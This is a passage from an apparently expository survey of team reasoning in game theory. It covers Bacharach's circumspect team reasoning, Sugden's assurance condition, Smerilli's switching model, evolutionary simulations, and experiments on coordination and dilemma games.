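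His example of such evidence is a paradox about trust that Sugden described in 2018. An investor can give up one unit, which grows to five, and a trustee then decides how to share the proceeds. Suppose both know that the trustee will return enough to make the investment profitable. Investing is then not kind, because the investor expects to gain, so a trustee who only reciprocates kindness has no reason to return anything. A theory of reciprocity might predict the right choices, yet be unable to explain how people make them when each knows what the other will do. The paradox shows how evidence about beliefs could count against a theory that fits the behaviour, although it concerns reciprocity rather than participatory motivations.

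Some economists may hope to rewrite team reasoning as a payoff transformation because they suspect it requires a group mind. Radzvilas and Karpus (2021), in *Team reasoning without a hive mind*, give this worry as one of two reasons why mainstream economists have paid the theory little attention. They argue that it is compatible with ontological individualism, the view that groups are nothing over and above individuals. Each member of a team does her own reasoning and performs her own action, even if her question is about "us". An economist can therefore accept team reasoning as a distinct way of thinking without believing that groups have minds.

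### Applying the same payoffs to other games

A payoff transformation is more informative if the same formula, with the same weights, predicts what a person will do in several games. Colman's transformation cannot do this, because the modeller must write a new matrix for each game after getting the prediction from another theory. Duijf's formula can make predictions across games if there is a fixed rule for calculating the team payoff.

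When *γ* is 0, the formula and simple team reasoning select the same actions in every game that meets the conditions of the fifth theorem, so a player's choices in those games don't show which one she is using. A player with a positive *γ* behaves differently. Duijf finds it implausible that people always sacrifice their own payoff to take part, and he sees an advantage in his formula because researchers could measure the trade-off. The table uses the average payoff as the team payoff. The middle column gives the value that *δ*/*γ* must exceed for the team's action to be best whatever the partner does. The last column applies to a player whose *δ* is three times her *γ*.

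| Game | *δ*/*γ* must exceed | Player with *δ* = 3*γ* |
|---|---|---|
| **Hi-Lo with payoffs of 2 and 1** | 1 | Chooses High |
| **First dilemma** | 2 | Cooperates |
| **Aumann's Stag Hunt** | 3.5 | Hunts stag if its probability exceeds 1/8 |
| **Second dilemma** | 4 | Cooperates if its probability exceeds 1/3 |
| **Hi-Lo with payoffs of 10 and 9** | 9 | Chooses High if its probability exceeds 6/19 |

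Each probability in the last column is the probability that the partner chooses the team's action. In the Stag Hunt, for example, the highest team payoff still possible is 9 if the player hunts stag and 7 if she hunts hare. If her partner hunts hare, stag is worth 9*δ* and hare is worth 7*γ* + 7*δ*, so stag is better only when *δ* exceeds 3.5*γ*. The *δ* of the player in the table is too low for this, but the probability of her partner hunting stag can be much lower for her than the seven eighths a selfish player would need.

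Team reasoners and participatory players differ most clearly in the two versions of Hi-Lo. A team reasoner who is sure that her partner reasons the same way chooses High in both, because coordinating on High yields 2 rather than 1 in the first version and 10 rather than 9 in the second. For the participatory player, High is dominant only in the first version. In the second, choosing High offers little extra for the team, and she could lose 9 if her partner chooses Low. If she were certain that her partner would choose Low, she would therefore choose High in the first version and Low in the second.

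## Team reasoning when partners may not reason as a team

In the simplest version of team reasoning, everyone in the group reasons as a member of it, and this is common knowledge. Bacharach wanted a theory that also covered groups in which some people might not reason this way. He called it unreliable team interaction in 1999 and, in his later book, circumspect team reasoning, in which those who reason as a team allow for the chance that others will not.

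### Choosing a plan that some members may not follow

Gold describes the model for two players. Each player independently has a probability omega (ω) of thinking of the game as a problem for the pair, in which case they follow the pair's plan. Otherwise, they act by default, choosing as an individual would, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. The plan specifies an action for each player, although either may fail to follow it, and the best plan is the one with the highest expected team payoff.

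Bacharach assumed that people who come to see a situation as a problem "for us" also get a sense of how likely others are to see it that way. This probability, omega, is then common knowledge among those who reason as a team, but not among everyone else. Gold and Sugden compare this with an underground organisation whose members have all taken the same oath. Each member knows what the others have sworn, without knowing who most of them are.

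In the second dilemma, a plan for both to cooperate can turn out in three ways.

| What happens | Probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Both follow the plan** | ω² | 3 |
| **Only one follows it** | 2ω(1 − ω) | 1 |
| **Neither follows it** | (1 − ω)² | 2 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives:

expected team payoff = 3ω² − 2ω + 2

A plan for both to defect yields 2 whatever ω is, and a plan for only one of them to cooperate yields 2 − ω, which is never better. A plan for both to cooperate yields 2 − 2ω + 3ω², so the pair should choose it only when ω exceeds 2/3. This plan yields 1.75 if ω is 0.5 and 2.32 if ω is 0.8.

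The same calculation with the first dilemma's averages of 2, 1.5 and 1 gives 1 + ω for the plan to cooperate and 1 for the plan to defect, so cooperation is the best plan whenever ω is above 0. The results differ because a lone cooperator raises the average from 1 to 1.5 in the first dilemma but lowers it from 2 to 1 in the second.

Gold gives a general formula for the threshold, with team payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. If *u*, the team payoff when only one player cooperates, is negative, the threshold is 2*u*/(2*u* − 1). In the second dilemma *u* is −1, which gives 2/3. In Gold and Sugden's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, *u* is −1/2 and the threshold is 1/2. If *u* is zero or more, the plan is to cooperate whenever omega is above 0.

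Bacharach used this model to explain why, in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, many people cooperate and many defect. He proposed that some see the game as a problem for the pair and the rest see it as a problem for themselves. The thresholds keep this explanation from being empty, because they prevent a modeller from simply setting omega equal to whatever share of people cooperated. In the second dilemma, if everyone who reasons as a team knows omega and uses the average payoff, the expected share of cooperators is either zero or at least two thirds. The 40 to 50 per cent who typically cooperate in experiments could therefore be team reasoners in a game like the first dilemma, but not in one like the second.

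Hi-Lo is harder to model because best-reply reasoning does not give individual reasoners a default action. Suppose they choose Low. If the team plans on High, the average payoff is 2 when both players reason as a team, 0 when only one does and 1 when neither does. Each average is 1 lower than in the second dilemma, and the team should plan on High only when omega, the probability that each player reasons as a team member, exceeds 2/3. If individual reasoners are equally likely to choose either action, High is the best plan whenever omega is above 0.

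### Whether a player counts her own chance of lapsing

The calculation for the second dilemma includes the possibility that the player doing it will not reason as a team. But by the time she does it, she knows that she is reasoning as a team. Given that knowledge, a plan to cooperate yields 3 with probability ω and 1 with probability 1 − ω, for an expected payoff of 1 + 2ω. This is more than 2 when ω exceeds 1/2, so the threshold is lower than before.

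The two standpoints lead to different plans when omega is between 1/2 and 2/3. At 0.6, planning to cooperate yields 1.88 if the player counts her own chance of lapsing and 2.2 if she does not, compared with 2 for planning to defect. Cooperation gains the team 1 if both players follow the plan and loses it 1 if only one does. Someone choosing the plan in advance must count the chance that either player is left cooperating alone, whereas a player who knows she has not lapsed counts only the chance that her partner lapses.

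According to Gold, Bacharach's team reasoners act on their "ex ante" probabilities, those they hold before learning who identifies with the group. Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, also use ex ante probabilities to define the value of a plan, but they leave open what would be rational for a player who already knows which team she is acting for. Gold, and Gold and Sugden, are less clear about the standpoint. They describe the calculation as made from within the "we" frame, but their formula includes the reasoner's own chance of lapsing.

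The earlier standpoint suits the idea that the plan belongs to the team. If omega is 0.6 and players use the later standpoint, the team averages 1.88 over many games, less than the 2 it would get by always defecting. A player who calculates 2.2 from the later standpoint is right about the games in which she reasons as a team, but she leaves out those in which she lapses and her partner cooperates alone. But nobody in the model chooses the plan in advance. Each player works it out only after coming to think as "we", so Bacharach needs her to disregard her knowledge that she is reasoning as a team. In the first dilemma the choice of standpoint makes no difference, because cooperation is the best plan from both.

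### Team benefactors under the same uncertainty

Suppose a player is a team benefactor, instead of a team reasoner, with probability ω, and otherwise defects. A benefactor weighs both players' payoffs equally, so in the second dilemma she cooperates only if she thinks her partner's probability of cooperating exceeds 1/3.

If benefactors cooperate, the probability of meeting a cooperator is ω, so cooperation among benefactors is an equilibrium when ω exceeds 1/3. But if benefactors defect, nobody cooperates, and defecting is the best reply at any ω. When ω exceeds 1/3, both equilibria therefore exist, and benefactors have no way to choose between them.

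| Omega | Benefactors | Team plan, counting one's own chance of lapsing | Team plan, not counting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 1/3** | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| **1/3 to 1/2** | Cooperate or defect | Defect | Defect |
| **1/2 to 2/3** | Cooperate or defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| **Above 2/3** | Cooperate or defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Benefactors can go wrong in two ways. If omega is 0.9, they may all defect and get 2, although cooperating would yield an expected average of 2.63. If omega is 0.5, they may all cooperate and get 1.75, although defecting would yield 2. In the second case, each benefactor cooperates because she takes it as given that other benefactors will, and she does not consider whether they would all do better by defecting.

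Pacuit and Roy prove in general that every equilibrium of Bacharach's model has a matching equilibrium among benefactors, but that benefactors can also have equilibria that are worse for the team. The second dilemma illustrates this result. Their own numerical example does not, because its team payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 make cooperation the best plan at every omega above 0, as in the first dilemma.

### Sugden's condition of assurance

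Circumspect team reasoners may cooperate with people who are very likely to exploit them. If omega is 0.1 in the first dilemma, the plan to cooperate yields an expected average payoff of 1.1, compared with 1 for defecting, so a team reasoner cooperates. Her own expected payoff is 0.2, whereas it would be 1.2 if she defected.

Bacharach used the term "restricted team reasoning" for cases where some people are known not to identify with the group. Those who do identify with it choose the best plan given what the others will do. Donald Regan's moral theory has the same structure, since on his theory people should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating and treat everyone else's behaviour as given. In the first dilemma, a lone team reasoner who is certain her partner will defect still cooperates, because this raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.5.

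Sugden rejects this because he thinks team reasoning should not leave people worse off. In his version, which Gold and Sugden call mutually assured team reasoning, a person is willing to do her part in the team's plan, but only if she has reason to believe that the other members identify with the group, accept its objective, and reason in the same way.

Under this condition, each person's readiness to act depends on the others' readiness, which may look circular. Gold and Sugden compare the condition to a treaty that takes effect once enough countries have ratified it. A country is committed once it ratifies, but it has to act only when enough others have ratified too. Similarly, a person can endorse team reasoning without yet having any reason to act on it. She can also decline to endorse it even if she is sure that others would do their part.

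Strangers playing a game once cannot see each other's commitments the way countries can see who has ratified a treaty. Gold and Sugden suggest that assurance can come from public promises or from experience. For example, if people in a town usually give directions when strangers ask, a resident may take this as evidence that other residents reason as a team. Such evidence would make team reasoning unnecessary in Hi-Lo, as Roth argued, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

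Sugden's theory has no counterpart to the threshold of 2/3. Gold points out that Sugden's agents team reason only if they have assurance; they do not maximise an expected payoff when they are uncertain about one another. The theory therefore leaves unclear whether a 90 per cent chance that the partner will cooperate is enough assurance.

The two theories differ most in games like the first dilemma, where Bacharach's team reasoners cooperate whatever they believe about their partners and Sugden's cooperate only with assurance. Pletzer and colleagues found a strong correlation between expecting cooperation and cooperating, which fits Sugden's theory more directly. Bacharach's theory can also accommodate this correlation if people who do not think as "we" expect less cooperation than those who do.

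### Wavering between "I" and "we"

Bacharach did not settle what determines omega. One suggestion was that people start to think as a group when they notice a common interest that none of them can secure alone and that they might fail to achieve by reasoning individually. This explains a switch from "I" to "we", but his theory did not account for a switch back, such as when a player starts to fear being double-crossed.

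In her doctoral thesis, the economist Alessandra Smerilli models how a player switches between thinking as an individual ("I") and as a group member ("we"). A player thinking as an individual arrives at a Nash equilibrium, and is more likely to switch to "we" the more the group could gain by leaving that equilibrium together. A player thinking as a group member arrives at the team's best combination of actions, and is more likely to switch back the more either player could gain by deviating alone. If *q* is the probability of switching from "I" to "we" at each step and *p* the probability of switching back, the probability that the player is thinking as "we" eventually settles at *q*/(*p* + *q*), regardless of how the player started. Smerilli uses this long-run probability as omega.

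In one of her examples, the players could raise their average payoff by 9 if they left the equilibrium together, and each could gain 5 by being the only one to abandon the team's best combination. If *q* is proportional to 9 and *p* to 10, the sum of the two individual gains, omega is 9/19, or about 47 per cent.

The same method gives an omega of 1/3 in both dilemmas, because in each, the pair could gain 1 and so could each individual. About a third of players should therefore cooperate in the first dilemma. Nobody should cooperate in the second, because 1/3 is below its threshold. In Hi-Lo, neither player gains by switching from High if the other chooses it, so a player who thinks as "we" has no temptation to switch back to thinking as "I".

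These figures depend on how temptation translates into switching, which the theory does not specify. Smerilli gives an omega of 1/2 for a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the fishing game. Averaging the individual gains would produce this value, while adding them would produce 1/3. In her model, a player's beliefs about her partner's frame of mind do not affect her wavering and matter only afterwards, when the player uses omega to choose a plan.

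Smerilli compares her approach with one by Jonathan Tan and Daniel Zizzo, who proposed that people are more likely to reason as a team when the players' payoffs are more positively correlated across the outcomes of a game. In the fishing game the correlation is −0.8. If the payoffs were rearranged so that a lone cooperator got 4 and a lone defector got 1, the correlation would still be −0.8, but cooperation would become dominant, and individual and team reasoning would lead to the same choice. Smerilli's model distinguishes the two games because it takes account of what players could gain by changing their actions.

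### Whether team reasoners would survive

An individual reasoner who defects against a team reasoner does better than her partner, so team reasoning might disappear from a population in which successful ways of thinking spread. Noichl and Marx (2023), in *Simulation of Group Agency*, describe the evidence as mixed. In an evolutionary model by Amadae and Lempert (2015), team reasoners playing the Prisoner's Dilemma died out. Newton (2017) found, in a slightly different model, that team reasoning could be stable even in that game. Angus and Newton (2015), who linked the emergence of shared intentions to cumulative culture, also found some support for the viability of team reasoning. A review by Ade and Roy (2023) examines how the mix of games people play affects whether team reasoning survives.

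To see why the mix matters, suppose a share *x* of the population are team reasoners, who cooperate in the first dilemma and choose High in Hi-Lo. The rest defect in the dilemma and choose High in Hi-Lo with probability one third, as in the game's mixed equilibrium. If people meet at random, their average payoffs are as follows.

| Game | Team reasoner | Individual reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| **First dilemma** | 2*x* | 1 + 2*x* |
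| **Hi-Lo** | 2/3 + 4*x*/3 | 2/3 |

In the dilemma, individual reasoners always have a payoff advantage of 1. In Hi-Lo, team reasoners have an advantage of 4*x*/3, where *x* is their share of the population, because they coordinate whenever they meet one another. If people play the two games equally often, team reasoners do better overall only when they make up more than three quarters of the population. Below that share, they would dwindle if the type with the higher payoff became more common. They could survive at a lower share if they met one another more often than by chance.

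Noichl and Marx simulated 100 agents on a grid, each playing only with its direct neighbours. They varied the proportions of three games, Hi-Lo, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the share of agents who were team reasoners. The other agents, whom they call classical, played a dominant strategy if there was one and otherwise randomised between their actions.

Each team reasoner kept its own estimate of omega, the share of team reasoners around it, and used the plan that was best for the team at that value. It learned by trying different values and tracking the payoffs that followed, usually over the last 12 rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, team reasoners switched to cooperating at an omega of about one third. Agents did not know which neighbour they had just played, so they could not use strategies like tit-for-tat. Because team reasoners looked for the omega that gave the highest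 payoff, they sometimes settled on a value that differed from the true share.

A higher proportion of Hi-Lo and Stag Hunt games favoured the team reasoners, and a higher proportion of Prisoner's Dilemmas favoured the classical agents. A larger share of team reasoners raised everyone's payoffs, except when the agents played only Hi-Lo, probably because an individual reasoner who randomises in Hi-Lo gets 2/3 whoever the partner is (see the table above). In one run, with 70 per cent team reasoners and equal numbers of Hi-Lo games and Prisoner's Dilemmas, neighbouring team reasoners formed clusters and sustained one another's expectations of cooperation.

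As Noichl and Marx acknowledge, this first simulation favoured the team reasoners because only they could learn. The individual reasoners were also weak competition in Hi-Lo, where real people overwhelmingly choose High. Noichl and Marx therefore ran a second version in which individual reasoners also learned an omega and took the presence of team reasoners into account. These agents chose the same actions as team reasoners in Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt but still defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the team reasoners' advantage disappeared. The result supports Browne's point that individuals can often benefit from a team without joining it, although these individuals chose their actions by modelling the team's plan.

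Neither version included reproduction or imitation, so the simulations show which agents earned more but not which would survive. Noichl and Marx expect that individual reasoners would probably win if agents spread by earning more than those they play with. They expect team reasoners to have a better chance if agents only need to reach a certain payoff, because a larger share of team reasoners raises payoffs for all. In the first dilemma with random meetings, for example, team reasoners would reach an average payoff of 1.5 once they made up three quarters of the population, while individual reasoners would reach it when only a quarter of the population were team reasoners.

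## Experiments on games with common interests

Almost everyone chooses High in a two-option Hi-Lo game, but this shows little about how they reason. Team reasoners choose High, as do individuals who expect their partners to choose at random and everyone above the lowest level in cognitive hierarchy theory. Experimenters therefore need games in which people who reason differently make different choices.

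### Holding social preferences constant

In the simplest common-interest games, such as Hi-Lo, both players get the same payoff in every cell. A selfish person, an altruist and someone who dislikes inequality then have the same best replies, so experimenters do not need to measure these preferences. Differences in behaviour are more likely to come from how people reason, what they expect of others, or mistakes. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a cooperator might be either an altruist or a team reasoner.

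The games do not control for every payoff transformation. Under Duijf's formula, for example, a player who cares only about taking part in the best group action makes the same choice as a team reasoner whenever a single combination of actions is best. The experiments can therefore test team reasoning against particular kinds of individual reasoning, but not against this kind.

### Options that look the same

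One solution, which goes back to Schelling, is to make the highest payoff hard to coordinate on. Suppose two players each see four cards, three marked 10 and one marked 9. Every card has a different pattern on its hidden side, and each player sees the cards in a different order. The players get the number on the card only if both choose the card with the same pattern.

If both players pick a 10, they match a third of the time and average 3.33 each. If both pick the 9, they always match and get 9 each, so a team reasoner picks the 9. A player who thinks her partner is equally likely to pick any of the four cards can expect 2.5 from a 10 and 2.25 from the 9, so she picks a 10.

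*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports experiments with games of this type in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In Amsterdam, large majorities chose the team's best option. In Nottingham, people chose all the options about equally often, so in a game with four options worth 10 and one worth 9, about a fifth picked the 9. Neither theory explains the Nottingham result, because team reasoners would all pick the 9 and anyone who expected others to choose at random would pick a 10.

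Both experiments also included games in which the options had equal payoffs and differed only in their labels. In one game, people had to choose the same brand from Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. The most common choice was Ford, perhaps because it was the only ordinary brand. Bardsley and colleagues compared such choices with what people picked when they had no one to match, and with what they guessed others would pick. In some games, the most common answer differed between these tasks. This is evidence against a version of cognitive hierarchy theory in which the lowest level chooses whatever stands out and everyone else bases their choices on that, although it did well in many other games. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that one experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

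The researchers suspected that the label games had influenced how people played the card-like games. In Amsterdam, the best label to choose was often the odd one out, which may have led people to see the lone 9 as a way to coordinate. If so, people may be willing to follow the team's best plan but fail to notice it without a hint.

Even the Amsterdam choices have another possible explanation. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, point out that cognitive hierarchy theory can predict the choice of the 9 if players group the options by description. Suppose the lowest level chooses at random between "a 10" and "the 9". In the game with three 10s, a player one level up can then expect 1/2 × 1/3 × 10 = 1.67 from a 10 and 1/2 × 9 = 4.5 from the 9. Random choice between descriptions divides every average by the same number, so this player ranks the options as a team would.

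### Adding losses

Bardsley and Ule separated the two explanations with a game that Herbert Gintis proposed in 2003. Each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount. If they differ, each loses the larger of the two numbers. The players' payoffs are still identical in every outcome, but choosing a high number is now risky.

The team does best when both players choose 10. But against a partner who chooses at random, a player loses 8 on average by choosing 10 and only 5.2 by choosing 2 or 3. Players at higher levels of the hierarchy also choose 2 or 3, because they expect those below them to do so. Gintis had suggested that team reasoning would fail completely in this game.

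Forty-four people played the game at the University of Amsterdam in 2006. Each received 15 euros, from which the experimenters could deduct losses. They also played a version in which a computer chose their partner's number at random and the partner received the resulting payoff. If people usually treat their partners as if they chose at random, they should choose the same numbers in both versions.

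With a human partner, 64 per cent of participants chose 10 and 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. With the random computer, 14 per cent chose 10. About two thirds changed their number between the two versions, so most were not treating a human partner as a random one. The most common choice with the computer was 1, which is slightly worse than 2, so people were not very good at responding to random choices even when they knew the choices were random.

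People might also have chosen 10 because it is a prominent number. In a second experiment, Bardsley and Ule kept the same ten numbers and losses but changed the rewards for matching, so that the best number varied. They also made the best number harder to work out, expecting that people who doubted their partner's arithmetic would choose low numbers instead.

- In the first game, prime numbers paid their full value and other numbers paid half, which made 7 the best choice.
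- In the second, the only number that paid its full value was the answer to 8!/7!, which is 8. The others paid half.
- In the third, the best number was the power to which 9 must be raised to give 59,049, which is 5. Matching on it paid 5, and matching on any other number paid 4.

Ninety people took part, each playing one of the three games.

| Game | Team's best number | Best choice against random partners | Chose the team's number | Chose the best reply to random partners |
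|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 10 | 2 or 3 | 64% | 7% |
| **Prime numbers** | 7 | 2 or 3 | 47% | 7% |
| **8!/7!** | 8 | 2 | 50% | 4% |
| **Power of 9** | 5 | 1 or 2 | 50% | 25% |

The most common choice changed with the team's best number, so the prominence of 10 cannot explain the results. Many of the people who missed the best number may have been unable to find it. Afterwards, participants played with a computer that they knew would choose the best number, and only 44 of the 90 chose it, the same total as with human partners. Of those who chose it when playing with the computer, 83 per cent had also chosen it with a person.

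Some participants seemed cautious about human partners. Of the 35 people who chose different numbers in the two versions, 26 chose the lower number with the person. But only 7 per cent of participants chose the team's number with the computer and a low number with a person, the pattern the hierarchy theory would predict for people who could solve the problem but doubted their partners.

These results are strong evidence against equal-likelihood reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory with a random lowest level, but they do not rule out best-reply reasoning based on accurate expectations. When 64 per cent of people choose 10, choosing 10 brings an average gain of about 2.7, while every other number brings a loss. A player who foresaw this would choose 10, but best-reply reasoning would not explain how she came to expect it. Stackelberg reasoning also selects 10, because a player who imagines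 her partner matching whatever she chooses will pick the number with the highest payoff.

In another individualistic theory, quantal response equilibrium, people make noisy best replies. They make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff, and their expectations take everyone's mistakes into account. Bardsley and Ule calculated that, at a noise level estimated from earlier experiments with other games, there is only one equilibrium, in which people are more likely to choose 1, 2 or 3 than any single higher number. At less than half that noise level, there is a second equilibrium in which players choose 10 with 87 per cent probability, but the low-number equilibrium remains. With less noise, the theory therefore allows the observed choices but doesn't explain why people coordinate on 10.

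### When people use collective reasoning

The Nottingham results suggest that people who can reason as a team may do so only in some games. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, tested which features of a game affect whether they do. Each participant played eighteen games with three options, shown as circles on a screen, and won money only if both players chose the same circle. Two circles had the same pair of payoffs with the players swapped, and the third had different payoffs. The table gives two of the games, with payoffs in euros.

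| Game | First circle | Second circle | Third circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal payoffs** | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 9, 9 |
| **Unequal payoffs** | 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 8, 7 |

In the first game, players who pick one of the 10s at random match half the time and average 5 each, so the third circle, the 9, is better for the pair. The same reasoning favours the third circle in all eighteen games. The circles' positions on the screen could in principle help players settle on one of the 10s, but this would work as well as choosing the 9 only if each player picked the same 10 with a probability of about 95 per cent.

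Faillo and colleagues compared team reasoning with level-k theory. Level-k theory is closely related to cognitive hierarchy theory, but each player responds only to the level immediately below her own. A level-1 player responds to random choices, so she picks the circle with the highest payoff for herself. In the second game, each player therefore chooses the circle that gives her 10, and they fail to match. Level-k theory implies that fewer than a third of people will choose the third circle in nine of the games and that more than a third will choose it in the other nine.

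Neither theory was consistently successful. People were more likely to reason collectively when the team's best option gave more equal payoffs than the alternatives, though this finding comes from comparisons that include games with unequal payoffs, where social preferences are no longer constant. They were less likely to reason collectively when each alternative looked better for both players, as the options paying 10 do beside the one paying 9. A player then has to notice that the mirrored circles are hard to tell apart before she can see why the least attractive option is best.

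Faillo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to a single theory is that different games prompt different kinds of reasoning. This fits Bacharach's view that features of a situation lead people to think as "we". It also means that if team reasoning explains people's choices in one coordination game, this is weak evidence that they will use it in another.

### Group identification and coordination

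Team reasoning theories also imply that people who identify more strongly with their partner should be more likely to choose the team's best option. Cognitive hierarchy theory gives no obvious reason to expect this. Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) looked for the link in *Testing team reasoning*, using games with cards like those described above. They measured identification by asking participants which of seven pairs of circles, ranging from separate to largely overlapping, best represented themselves and their partner.

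In the first experiment, 632 British and American students made ten choices online at 5p per point. Thom and colleagues tried to make half of them feel part of a pair. These participants counted words like "we" and "our" in a text and learned that their partner shared their nationality and political preference. A single die roll also determined whether both partners' winnings tripled. The other half counted words like "they", received no such information about their partner, and had separate rolls.

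The treatment did not have its intended effect on closeness, which averaged 3.28 in the first group and 3.12 in the second. The data were about eight times as likely if the treatment had no effect as if it had one. The two groups made similar numbers of choices consistent with team reasoning, 4.82 and 4.94 out of ten. Across all participants, however, closeness and team-consistent choices were weakly correlated (r = 0.18), with closeness accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in choices.

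For the second experiment, 220 people came in pairs of friends to a laboratory at Royal Holloway, University of London. Some played with their friend and others with a stranger. They made twenty choices from sets of cards that could distinguish several strategies, and earned 10p per point. The averages below are what each player gets if both pick a card with the same number.

| Cards | Both pick a 10 | Both pick a 9 | Both pick the 1 |
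|---|---|---|---|
| **Five 10s and one 9** | 2 | 9 | – |
| **Five 10s and one 1** | 2 | – | 1 |
| **Three 10s, two 9s and one 1** | 3.33 | 4.5 | 1 |

A team reasoner who maximises the average picks the 9 in the first set, a 10 in the second and a 9 in the third. Someone who always picks the odd one out chooses the 9 in the first set and the 1 in the other two.

Friends felt much closer to each other than strangers did, with average closeness scores of 4.53 and 2.20. But friends made only slightly more team-consistent choices (10.04 out of 20, compared with 9.63), and the difference was not statistically significant. The correlation between closeness and team-consistent choices was 0.25 among strangers and 0.07 among friends, the latter too small to distinguish from zero.

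Thom and colleagues then grouped participants by their pattern of choices over all twenty sets, an analysis they had not planned in advance.

| Strategy | Strangers | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| **Team reasoning** | 46% | 21% |
| **Picking the highest number** | 40% | 59% |
| **Picking the lowest number or the odd one out** | 14% | 21% |

Because both players always received the same payoff, greater concern for a friend cannot easily explain this difference. Thom and colleagues suggest that friends tried to predict each other's choices instead of reasoning as a team. Friends' own priorities, between matching and winning more points, were closely related to those they attributed to their partners (a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.34 among strangers). But the attributions were inaccurate, and friends did no better than strangers, matching on an average of 4.63 cards compared with 5.24 for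 strangers.

The experiments therefore do not show that identifying with a partner causes team reasoning. The first did not increase identification, and in the second, much greater closeness did not lead to significantly more team-consistent choices. The correlation among strangers is still difficult for cognitive hierarchy theory to explain, even in versions that could account for the choices themselves. But the correlation might also have arisen because participants rated their closeness after playing.

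The first experiment provides some evidence against another explanation, that people choose the best option because they expect similar people to do the same. The treatment made participants see their partners as slightly more similar to themselves, but it did not change their choices. Controlling for perceived similarity reduced the correlation between closeness and team-consistent choices only from 0.18 to 0.13.

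### What players say about their reasoning

Choices can rule out some explanations, but they are only indirect evidence of how people think, so Thom and colleagues also asked participants which strategy they had used. In the second experiment, 44 per cent said they had chosen the card whose points value stood out, and 34 per cent said they had always chosen a card worth the most points. Their behaviour matched these reports: the first group averaged 13.62 team-consistent choices and the second averaged 6.37. However, "choosing what stands out" could describe either a team reasoner or someone following a simple habit.

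According to Faillo and colleagues, van Elten and Penczynski (2015) reconstructed players' reasoning from messages the players wrote during a game to recommend a choice to another player. Very few messages mentioned the difficulty of coordinating on one of two equilibria that look the same. Players who overlook this difficulty have no reason to prefer a lone 9 to several 10s, even if they are asking what would be best for the pair.

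## Experiments on games where group and individual reasoning diverge

Choosing High in a Hi-Lo game is consistent with standard game theory, because both players choosing High is an equilibrium. Some experimenters therefore use games with only one Nash equilibrium and a different combination of actions that is better for both players. Selfish players who know each other to be rational should play their equilibrium actions, whereas team reasoners should play their parts in the better combination. The drawback is that the players' interests partly conflict, so a player who cares about her partner's payoff may also have a reason to deviate from the equilibrium.

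### Five games with one equilibrium

Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, had 81 people, mostly students, play five games of this kind, and paid them according to one game picked at random. The fourth game has these payoffs, in pounds:

| Game 4 | Player 2 chooses C | Player 2 chooses D | Player 2 chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses C** | 8, 8 | 9, 6 | 5, 9 |
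| **Player 1 chooses D** | 6, 9 | 7, 7 | 5, 5 |
| **Player 1 chooses E** | 9, 5 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

A selfish player's best reply is E if her partner chooses C or E, and C if her partner chooses D. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to choose E, and they then get £6 each. If both chose C, they would get £8 each, the highest total in the game. In the experiment, 86 per cent chose C and 7 per cent chose E.

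An individual with prosocial payoffs would make the same choice. If player 1 gives player 2's payoff the same weight as her own, she values each outcome at the total:

| Game 4, player 1's effective payoffs at *w* = 1 | Player 2 chooses C | Player 2 chooses D | Player 2 chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses C** | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| **Player 1 chooses D** | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| **Player 1 chooses E** | 14 | 10 | 12 |

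C is best in every column, so she can choose it without predicting what player 2 will do. The same holds for any weight between 1/3 and 2. An inequity-averse player with a *β* above 1/4 would also choose C if she expected her partner to choose it, because choosing E would put her £4 ahead. Even a selfish player might choose C if she thinks her partner is equally likely to choose any option, because she can then expect £7.33 from C, £6.67 from E and £6 from D.

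Choices in the other four games are harder to account for with rival explanations. The table compares people's choices with those of a selfish player who expects others to choose at random, and with those of a prosocial player with a weight of 1.

| Game | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E | Selfish, random partner | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 53% | 32% | 15% | D | C if she expects C, D if she expects E |
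| **2** | 57% | 4% | 40% | E | C, though E is as good if she expects E |
| **3** | 56% | 40% | 5% | C or D | C if she expects C or D, E if she expects E |
| **4** | 86% | 6% | 7% | C | C |
| **5** | 54% | 0% | 46% | E | C if she expects C, E if she expects D |

In Games 1 and 3, many more people chose D than the equilibrium option E. D is a good selfish reply to a partner who chooses at random, so this result fits Sugden's (2008) suggestion in *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory* that some participants were team reasoners and others followed cognitive hierarchy theory. If about 55 per cent chose C as team reasoners and most of the rest replied selfishly as if their partners chose at random, nearly everyone should have chosen C in Game 4, where both kinds of reasoning lead to it.

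However, the 55 per cent may not have been team reasoners. In each game, between 76 and 88 per cent of those who chose C said they expected their partner to choose it too. Colman and colleagues conclude that these players deliberately gave up money, since each could have earned £1 more by choosing a different option. C was therefore not a selfish best reply, but it is the best reply to C in all five games for anyone with a weight between 1/2 and 2.

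The problem arises in any game the experimenter designs, because the team's best plan is always an equilibrium among team benefactors. A benefactor who expects her partner to follow that plan therefore has a reason to follow it too.

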